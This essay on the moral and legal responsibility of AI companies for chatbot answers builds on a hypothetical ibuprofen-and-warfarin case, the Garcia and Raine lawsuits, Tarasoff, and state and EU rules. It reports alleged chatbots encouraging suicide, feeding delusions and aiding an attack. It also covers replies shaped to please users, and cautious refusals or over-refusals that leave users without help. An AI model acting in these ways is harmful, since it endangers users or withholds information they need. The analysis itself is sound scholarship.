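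Someone who asks an AI whether a drug is safe, and can't judge for himself, depends on the answer. The AI company decides how its system produces answers and how thoroughly to test it. Under Goodin's principle, the company therefore has some responsibility to protect him, even if its terms of use deny that it gives medical advice. *The Stranger Ethic* describes one of Goodin's examples, in which a badly injured person tells the only bystander to call an ambulance. The bystander has a duty to call one, although he never agreed to help anyone.

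*Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) notes that definitions of vulnerability often mention an increased risk of harm, a reduced ability to protect oneself, or both. The man has both, since his blood thinner raises the risk and he doesn't know about the interaction, but so does the man who read the book. Their cases differ in what others can do for them. Goodin treats a "special ability to help" as the crucial factor in placing a duty on a particular person. The author can print a longer list of exceptions and hope that the right readers find it, while the company can build a system that warns this man in the first sentence of its answer.

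One difficulty is that many people could have warned him, including the doctor who prescribed the blood thinner and the pharmacist who supplied it. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, another essay on the same blog, suggests that Goodin overstates his case. Vulnerability may explain why somebody should help but not who should, which may depend partly on voluntary acts.

In the ibuprofen case, the same company has the duty whether duties arise from voluntary acts or from dependence. It chose to offer a chatbot that answers health questions, and the man chose to ask the chatbot one. Similarly, according to *Promises and Contracts*, Goodin thinks promises bind people mainly because others rely on them in making plans. A company's advertising can create expectations that people rely on, even without an explicit promise.

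Panitch and Horne raise a more fundamental objection in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*. They call vulnerability a "middle-man" in moral arguments, because being at risk is bad only if the harm one is at risk of is bad. On that view, the bleeding is what matters, and both men bled. But they are criticizing attempts to justify the welfare state, and they accept that vulnerability can help to explain duties to care for people who depend on us. To decide who should have prevented a bleed, we need to know who could have prevented it and who was depending on them, as well as how bad it was.

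The argument from dependence covers more cases than the others, because it could apply even if the man had never mentioned his blood thinner. He would still have depended on the answer, and the company could have made its chatbot ask what else he takes. The duty is limited by the burden of asking such questions. It would be reasonable to ask about other medicines before answering a question about painkillers, but not before explaining how to fix a tap.

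### Who knew, who intended and whom the man trusted

The arguments so far apply most easily to a human adviser who hears the facts, makes a judgment and gives an answer. In the ibuprofen case, only the model was told about the blood thinner.

The man's complaint doesn't depend on whether a language model knows things in the way a person does, which is disputed. Suppose a nurse at a clinic writes "warfarin" on a patient's form and the doctor prescribes ibuprofen without looking at it. The clinic can't excuse itself by saying that the doctor didn't know, because it collected the information to treat the patient and then failed to make sure the doctor used it. The same reasoning seems to apply if software fills in the form. If so, premise 4, about what the provider knows, is weak even though no employee knew about the man.

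Someone who rejects the comparison with a clinic can still distinguish the company from the author of a health book, because the company can build a system that responds to each user who mentions a medicine. Their general knowledge is similar. The company knew that some users would mention their medicines and that models sometimes overlook what users say, and the author knows that some unidentified readers take blood thinners. Critics who can't show that the company knew about the man can therefore base their argument on its ability to help him.

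In the ibuprofen case, nobody intended the man to bleed or to receive a reply that ignored his medication. Marks reports in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose treating AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judging them by objective standards instead of by mental state. Here, one could ask what a reasonably careful adviser would have said with the same information. This approach works well for carelessness, which doesn't require bad intentions in people either, but less well for manipulation and betrayal, which depend on someone's attitude towards the person wronged.

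Trust raises a similar problem. Hinchman thinks that when we trust someone, we rely on her attitude to our reliance, and a chatbot may have no such attitude. But the people who work for the company that makes it can have one. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out that human–machine interaction always includes a third actor, the people or organisations that develop the machine. Developers can take users' reliance seriously by testing whether the chatbot ignores users' medicines and fixing the failures they find. They are the ones who can let the man down, even if he never thinks about them.

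### Friends, pharmacists and information fiduciaries

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, ask what would make a relationship between a user and an AI assistant appropriate. They base their minimum requirements on values that several ethical traditions apply to relationships between people.

The ibuprofen reply does not clearly violate the value of benefit, because the relationship can still help the man overall despite one bad answer. The reply is harder to reconcile with autonomy, since valid consent requires enough information and he lacked the fact that mattered most. It fails most clearly on care, which involves attending to a particular person's needs and situation. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that they draw on Western philosophy and that other cultures may judge such relationships differently.

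People's duties to each other also depend on their roles. Duncan (2025) observes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that friends are allowed, and often expected, to offer advice when acquaintances are not. General-purpose assistants have no settled role. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins confiding in it for emotional support. Companies could argue that nobody can say which standards apply to a system that resembles a friend, a pharmacist and a search engine within the same hour.

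That is a difficulty for questions about love or grief, but much less so for the ibuprofen question. We would expect a friend, a pharmacist, or even a stranger who chose to answer to mention the risk if they knew of it and had just heard about the blood thinner. Leaving it out would be excusable only if the AI were like a search engine, but a search engine doesn't reply to him as though it had followed the conversation.

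Balkin (2015) defines an "information fiduciary" as someone who, because of their relationship with another person, has special duties regarding information obtained through that relationship. Doctors and lawyers are his traditional examples. He proposes extending this legal role to online businesses that hold personal information, which would then owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty.

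The debate about this proposal has mostly concerned companies that exploit what they know about people, whereas the man complains that the company made too little use of what he had told it. Both complaints fit the idea of a fiduciary, since a client wants a lawyer to keep his secrets and also to remember them when giving advice. A duty of loyalty would also weigh against a chatbot withholding a warning to keep its user happy.

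Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* challenges the comparison of digital platforms to doctors and lawyers. Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a platform's stockholders can profit from users' addiction and discord, so it is hard to see how the company could put users first without drastically changing its business. Marks reports that the original fiduciary proposal never took hold in law, but attributes this to the nature of digital platforms rather than to the fiduciary idea itself.

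A company that collects medical information to improve its answers could have a duty to make sure its answers about medicines use that information. This duty is narrower than undivided loyalty, which the man doesn't need, and it wouldn't require the company to give up making money from him.

### How the man's complaint varies

The four arguments give different results for the different ways in which the man might have received the same sentence.

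| Version of the case | Did anyone invite his trust? | Was his medication known? | Was there hidden influence? | Who could have protected him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reads it in a book | Only in the book's general accuracy | No | No | The author, by printing a list of exceptions |
| He never mentions the blood thinner to the chatbot | Yes, to some extent, since he asked about himself | No | No | The company, by making the chatbot ask |
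| He mentioned it in another conversation last spring | Yes, especially if the company advertises memory | Possibly stored, but not necessarily retrieved | Only if the company hides the limits of memory | The company, by making memory reliable for medicines |
| A connected record lists warfarin | Yes, since the company encouraged him to connect it | Available to the system, though possibly out of date | Only if the company hides how it uses records | The company, by checking the record or asking him to confirm it |
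| He mentioned it three messages earlier | Yes | Yes, in the model's input | Only if training to please users suppressed the warning | The company, by testing for ignored medicines |
| The chatbot asks about it and discards the answer | Yes, and misleadingly | Collected, then thrown away | Yes, if the questions are there to make the reply convincing | The company, by using the answer or not asking |

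The case is hardest to judge if the man mentioned his medication last spring. People don't expect a friend to remember every prescription mentioned months ago, but a doctor keeps notes because her memory is unreliable and her patients depend on her to remember. If a company advertises memory as a reason to use its chatbot, the chatbot is more like the doctor. If the company tells users plainly that the chatbot may not recall old conversations, the man has more reason to mention his medication again.

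### When the duty is to say more

A company whose chatbot declined all questions about drugs would avoid misleading the man, but he might take the tablets anyway. If the duty comes from knowing about his medication or from his dependence on the answer, refusing to answer doesn't satisfy it. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, Goodin explicitly includes harm that results from other people's omissions or neglect. The bystander in his example has to call the ambulance as well as avoid making the injury worse.

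An essay about AI and relationships on the technology site Stuff discusses a chatbot that insists on changing the subject when a user says he feels depressed. That response breaks the norm of care if the chatbot's role is that of a friend, though it might be acceptable in a different role. A cautious response can therefore fail the person it is meant to protect.

The man with the sore knee needs the chatbot to tell him that ibuprofen can cause bleeding in people who take his kind of medicine, and to suggest that he ask a pharmacist about an alternative such as paracetamol. If he has already taken a tablet, he needs to know which symptoms need urgent care.

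An adviser's duties to him are also limited. For most people in his position, a few tablets would do no harm, and he might reasonably decide that a weekend with his grandchildren is worth a small risk. A chatbot that nagged him or exaggerated the danger would interfere with that decision. Once he understands how ibuprofen affects someone on his medication, his choice is free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's reason for holding the reader of a book responsible applies just as fully to him.

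## How courts and legislatures are classifying chatbot answers

If the man with the sore knee sued in December 2026, he would find few court decisions about chatbots to rely on. Most of the American lawsuits are at an early stage, when a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a valid legal claim. So when a judge lets a case continue, that doesn't mean the chatbot did what the complaint describes or that the company will have to pay.

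| Lawsuit | What the plaintiffs allege | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A 14-year-old killed himself after becoming addicted to AI characters | A judge let most claims continue in May 2025, and the parties later settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and similar California cases | ChatGPT guided people towards suicide or self-harm | A single judge is handling them together and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026 |
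| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother | A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case |
| A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI | ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment | The pastor has filed a complaint in California |
| Three suits over the Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
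| *Gavalas v. Google* | The Gemini chatbot encouraged a man to kill himself | His father filed the complaint in March 2026 |

### What *Garcia* decided

Character.AI is an app in which people talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia alleged that her son fell in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones* and killed himself after it seemed to encourage him. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had helped develop the technology. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in central Florida, let most of her claims go ahead.

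Conway accepted that courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, the rule applied in *Winter*, the mushroom case. But she held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" (quoted by law professor Goldman in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025) lists among the alleged defects characters with human mannerisms, no check on users' ages, no way to exclude indecent content and no way to report problems. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

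A failure to account for a user's medication is harder to classify as design or content than a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character said. The man's complaint depends on the reply he received. Among the defects alleged in Garcia, the human mannerisms are the most similar, because a chatbot displays them mostly through its words. Conway treated them as part of the app's design without explaining how to separate them from its content.

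Conway's order stated only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of Character Technologies' language models was speech. News reports often get this wrong. Courthouse News, for example, quoted the order but reported that she had found the models "are not speech". She let the companies invoke their users' right to receive information. They had also compared chatbots to other media that the First Amendment protects, such as video games, but Conway replied that they had to explain the similarity, not merely assert it. Another company could therefore win on the same question with a better argument, or Character Technologies could have done so later in the case.

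Her ruling on negligence received less attention but is a greater threat to the parity argument. Conway held that by releasing the app to the public, the companies had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and therefore owed a duty of care. On that reasoning, a company could owe this duty even if premise 4 is true and it knows as little about the individual as a publisher does. But Putnam also released something risky to the public, and it owed the mushroom hunters no such duty. Conway did not explain the difference at length, and other judges do not have to follow her.

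FIRE, the free speech group, filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling.

### OpenAI's answers to the suits against it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT helped Adam prepare to kill himself and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use. According to ThePrint, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

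The terms of use resemble the disclaimer that protected Heller's bank, but they are a weaker defense. A bank can expect a business customer to read a disclaimer and allow for it. A company that offers a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people can predict that some distressed teenagers will break its rules, and a rule does little to protect them unless the chatbot enforces it.

By August 2026, no court had decided whether the Raines were right. In February, Murphy combined their suit with at least eight others and paused challenges to the complaints (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The proceeding's name does not mean that a court has held ChatGPT to be a product. In the next reported step, also administrative, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*,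 2026).

In the federal case about the man who killed his mother, the judge decided only that the case need not wait for a similar one in state court. That decision is also easy to misread, because Courthouse News reported that he had "allowed claims" against OpenAI to proceed.

The Florida pastor's suit is the closest to the ibuprofen case. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. To win a negligence claim, he would have to show that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor in time. But he alleges that the advice was inaccurate, so he wouldn't face one problem that the man with the sore knee has, which is that "Most adults can use ibuprofen"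 is true.

The Florida State University cases test how far a company is responsible for accurate information its chatbot gives. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in May 2026. The gunman has pleaded not guilty. Joshi alleges that he asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have designed the system to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August.

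OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of these suits. It argues, among other things, that ChatGPT is not a product and that OpenAI isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In response to one of the suits, it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has answered that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

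If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT is not a product, strict product liability claims would fail, but negligence claims could still proceed. In lawsuits against social media companies, a California judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims over how they worked. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) describes trial courts elsewhere reaching inconsistent conclusions about whether apps are products. It also describes a federal court that tried to simplify the problem by considering each function of an app separately. Under that approach, a chatbot's memory might be a product even if its opinions were not.

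The argument about factual information is stronger. Brown (2026) argues in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that did not obviously reveal an intention to kill. A campus guide could print the same kind of information, such as the student union's busiest hours. Joshi's complaint relies on the pattern of the whole conversation, alleging that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots". If the case continues, the court would have to use the chat logs to settle the factual dispute over whether there were enough warning signs to connect.

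### The analogy with *Tarasoff*

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* is the main precedent for a duty to act on what someone reveals in a private conversation. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) explains the case and proposes extending a narrow version of that duty to AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They asked the campus police to detain him, but the police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

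California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty applies only if the therapist could reasonably identify the potential victim. According to Lior, 29 states now impose such a duty, 17 let therapists decide whether to disclose a threat, and four have no rule.

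The analogy fits best when a company's staff have already reviewed the conversations. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of an 18-year-old in British Columbia because of what she had discussed with ChatGPT. Staff considered telling the police but found no evidence of an immediate risk. In February 2026, she carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including her. Lior calls this a relatively straightforward case for a duty because the system flagged the conversations and people then read them.

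The complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* alleges that Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks but that the company never restricted it. If that is true, Google would have difficulty arguing that it could not have known he was at risk. It could still argue that a flag for sensitive content is very different from a therapist's judgment that someone is dangerous.

The Florida State University cases are harder than either of these if no employee saw the conversations. Under *Tarasoff*, a duty can arise from what a therapist should have realised, so OpenAI's ignorance would not necessarily protect it. But even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and Lior doubts that AI developers would do better.

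The number of users makes this problem much worse. Suppose 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a shooting, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. These numbers are invented, and the detector is probably better than any that exists. It would flag about 119 dangerous people and 1.2 million harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. Reporting all of them to the police would be a serious invasion of privacy, and reviewing them by hand would require staff to read a huge number of private conversations.

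Lior also worries that companies might stop monitoring conversations to avoid learning things that create a duty. She thinks courts would reject such deliberate ignorance. She would limit the duty to conversations that automatic systems flag as dangerous, and suggests that users could name an emergency contact in case they become a danger to themselves.

One court has ordered a company to act against a particular user. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, claiming that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, after learning of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was temporary and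 came from an emergency hearing, so it didn't establish that OpenAI owed her damages. But the facts resemble *Tarasoff* more than most chatbot cases do, because the possible victim had identified herself.

The duty in *Tarasoff* arose from the relationship between therapist and patient. AI companies deny having any such relationship with their users, so the man with the sore knee would have to establish one before he could rely on the case. But he is asking for much less than Tarasoff's parents did. They wanted the doctors to break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, whereas he wanted the chatbot to tell him something about his own medication. An unnecessary warning would take him a few seconds to read and would not involve the police.

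### Separating a chatbot's design from what it says

Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it has been the most disputed part of *Garcia*. Goldman calls it "completely nonsensical." He argues that a developer's design choices are themselves a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that a missing age check cannot be a defect, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. That last objection became weaker in June 2025, a month after *Garcia*, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

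Lyons thinks Garcia's claim was about content, whatever her lawyers called it, because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot had said. He compares it to *Snyder v. Phelps*, in which the Supreme Court protected protesters who had picketed military funerals with offensive signs. The family in that case had sued for emotional distress. Such a claim can apply to any kind of conduct, but a jury could not decide this one without judging the protesters' message. Lyons concludes that Garcia's claim should have faced strict scrutiny and would probably have failed.

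This argument is hard to reconcile with malpractice law. When a doctor tells a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, the harm also comes entirely from what the doctor said. In *Chiles*, the counselling case, the Supreme Court still distinguished a patient's suit for compensation from a state's ban on expressing a view. The funeral protesters were also speaking about public affairs, and the family hadn't asked them for advice. So a court may have to consider what was said to decide a case, but it can do that without punishing anyone for an opinion.

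A better test is whether the company could fix the alleged defect without removing any idea from the chatbot. It could add a reporting button or an age check without changing any replies. It could also train the model to account for medicines that users mention, and the model could still say "Most adults can use ibuprofen" to anyone asking about adults in general. A claim that a chatbot should not have discussed suicide at all, or should have expressed disapproval of a user's politics, would fail this test. Human mannerisms fall in between. A company can make a character less lifelike without deleting an idea, but a novelist would reasonably regard a lifelike character as part of the expression.

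The dispute would matter less if the law professor Peter Salib were right that AI outputs are not protected speech. He compares a developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's own expression. He distinguishes chatbots from video games, which designers make to convey particular messages. He still thinks the First Amendment limits how the government may regulate chatbots. In his view, AI outputs belong with listening and tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, which the amendment protects less strictly than speech itself.

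Goldman replies that "words strung together" are speech by definition, and that courts should ask who is speaking. Companies have the same free speech rights as people. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also says Conway was wrong to refuse to recognise chatbot output as speech. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that a ruling that AI output is unprotected would affect much more than companion apps, because people use AI throughout their work to communicate, find information and create knowledge. A state might, for example, try to stop chatbots from criticising its governor. Salib could answer that such a law would still violate the rights of people who want to hear the criticism.

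The dispute matters less to an injured user. If the ibuprofen reply is protected speech, the man can still argue that he has to prove what a malpractice patient would, carelessness and injury. If it isn't protected, he still has to show that the company owed him a duty.

Companies also have a reason to avoid calling a chatbot's words their own. Goldman suggests that the defendants in *Garcia* may have relied on users' rights because claiming to be the publisher could have hurt them in other cases, such as defamation suits. But a Munich court has held that AI Overviews, the summaries Google's AI writes above its search results, are Google's own words. A search engine can plausibly say that the pages it lists are their authors' responsibility, but it is harder to say this about a new statement it has composed from those pages, which none of the authors may have written. The ruling doesn't apply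 in the United States, and being responsible for a statement is not the same as owing its reader a duty of care. Still, the same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a chatbot's reply, and it would undermine any comparison between the chatbot's company and an importer of somebody else's book.

### Where written rules draw the line

Some state legislatures have drawn a line for therapy themselves instead of waiting for judges to do it. A 2025 Illinois law forbids anyone to provide therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to be therapy, so it draws a similar distinction between published and personal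 advice.

Nevada's law, also from 2025, concentrates on what companies claim. They may not say that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offer one that they have programmed to do what only a licensed person may do. The penalty can reach $15,000. Barthold, who defends the parity argument, would accept a narrow rule against false claims to hold a licence. The rest of both laws is more vulnerable after *Chiles* because they restrict conversations about a particular subject. Unlike Colorado's law, though, they don't favour one view over another, and Justice Kagan thought that viewpoint-neutral laws might face a less demanding test.

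A New York bill, S7263, would cover many more professions. As introduced in 2025, it would bar owners from letting their chatbots give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to the unlicensed practice of medicine, law or certain other professions if a person gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and owners could not escape liability simply by telling users they were talking to a machine.

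The bill's reach would depend on what counts as practising a profession. New York's highest court considered that question in 1967, after lawyers tried to stop Norman Dacey, a non-lawyer, from selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of legal forms and instructions. The court allowed the book, adopting the reasoning of a lower-court dissent that defined practising law as advising a particular person about a particular situation. If courts read S7263 the same way, a chatbot could explain how wills work but could not tell a user which will to sign.

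OpenAI's usage policies draw a similar line. Since October 2025, they have prohibited using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The rule governs how customers use the system and doesn't describe what ChatGPT will answer. OpenAI could cite it as evidence that the man had no right to rely on the reply. He could answer that OpenAI invites people to connect their medical records, and that few people would expect anyone to need a licence to say that two drugs don't mix.

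The European Union has taken a different approach in Directive 2024/2853, which counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. But its preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the contents of media files and e-books as examples. The directive replaces the law applied in *Krone*, the horseradish case, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was at fault. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, provided that the person shows it is likely. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

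The dose calculator and the advice column show how differently these lines work.

| Source of advice | New York's S7263 | EU Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose calculator on a web page | Outside, because a form is not a chatbot | Software, so a wrong dose could make it defective |
| The same calculator inside a chatbot | Possibly inside, if calculating a patient's dose counts as practising medicine | Software, as before |
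| Newspaper column answering a reader's letter | Outside, because a columnist is not a chatbot | Information, so not a product |
| Chatbot answering the same letter | Inside if the answer would require a licence | The system is software, but the company could argue that its answer is information |

The New York bill treats the calculator differently depending on whether someone fills in a form or answers a chatbot's questions, even though the formula and the risk are the same. The chatbot version might be safer, because it could detect that the user had entered his weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The bill also does not cover a newspaper columnist who gives one reader personal advice, although other laws on unlicensed practice might apply to her.

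A bigger problem is that S7263 could discourage the safer answer in the ibuprofen case while allowing the dangerous one. "Most adults can use ibuprofen" is general information, so the bill might allow it. "Avoid ibuprofen, because you take warfarin" is advice to a particular person about his treatment, so it is more likely to count as practising medicine. A user who received a good warning would have no losses to sue for, but a company that has to set a general policy in advance may decide that general answers carry less risk.

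The EU line works well for the calculator. Its output is information, but few people would accept that as an excuse for a wrong dose, because the software is meant to produce the right one. The man with the sore knee could make the same argument about a chatbot that invites health questions and fails to use his answers. The approach is harder to apply to the advice column. There is no formula for answering a letter about a quarrel between sisters, so a court would struggle to say what counts as a defect. The directive's text doesn't settle whether a generated reply is more like a calculator's result or an e-book's contents, so courts will have to decide.

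### How much useful speech liability would cost

Premise 5 is that liability for AI answers would deprive the public of as much useful speech as liability for publishers would. Goldman goes further. He told MLex that "GenAI is done" if AI companies are liable for the harms people experience, because nobody can build a model that is incapable of causing harm. That would be a good objection to making companies pay for every injury, but it is less persuasive against negligence, which requires only reasonable care. Hospitals can't prevent all harm either, and they remain open despite malpractice suits.

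Companies' behaviour so far supports both sides. After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents whose children may be in distress. It also launched new health features in 2026 while facing lawsuits over health advice and suicide, which is evidence against the idea that the threat of liability quickly makes companies abandon whole subjects. But in November 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, a ban that also affected many teenagers who had used the app harmlessly.

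The Illinois law had a similar effect. The company behind Ash, an AI app designed for therapy, stopped offering it in the state, but people there could still discuss their problems with ChatGPT. If a specialised app is safer than a general chatbot, a rule that drives out only the specialised app leaves users worse off. Such rules mostly hurt people who can't afford a therapist, doctor or lawyer, because they may have nobody else to ask.

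None of this shows what would happen if companies began losing cases. They have been responding to complaints, settlements and bad publicity, and a large jury award might frighten them much more. OpenAI could probably survive one, but a small developer might not. Conway let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, and Goldman fears that companies may stop letting others build on their models if they can be held liable for the resulting products. The public would then have fewer chatbots to choose from, even if the remaining ones answered the same questions.

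The harm a lawsuit could do also depends on what the plaintiff asks for. The man with the sore knee would be asking for compensation for one bleed, but a government can seek changes that affect every user. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). That would affect even the users whom a more accurate model would have helped. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the lawsuit offers a playbook for other plaintiffs and suggestions for legislators whether or not it succeeds. Texas has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI,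 Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible for strict liability, bans on advice in whole professional fields, and orders that stop development, and much less plausible for a duty to test for specific, known failures. A publisher that had to check every book might print fewer, but an AI company can test each model once for whether it ignores a user's medicines, then improve the answers for every user.

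Even that duty could make other answers worse. The company could measure this effect by asking the model 10,000 ordinary questions about painkillers before and after changing it to comply. If the new version warned people on warfarin but refused 200 questions that the old one had answered well, a court could weigh those refusals against the bleeds the warnings would prevent. If it refused none, the company would have little support for its argument that the duty restricts useful speech.
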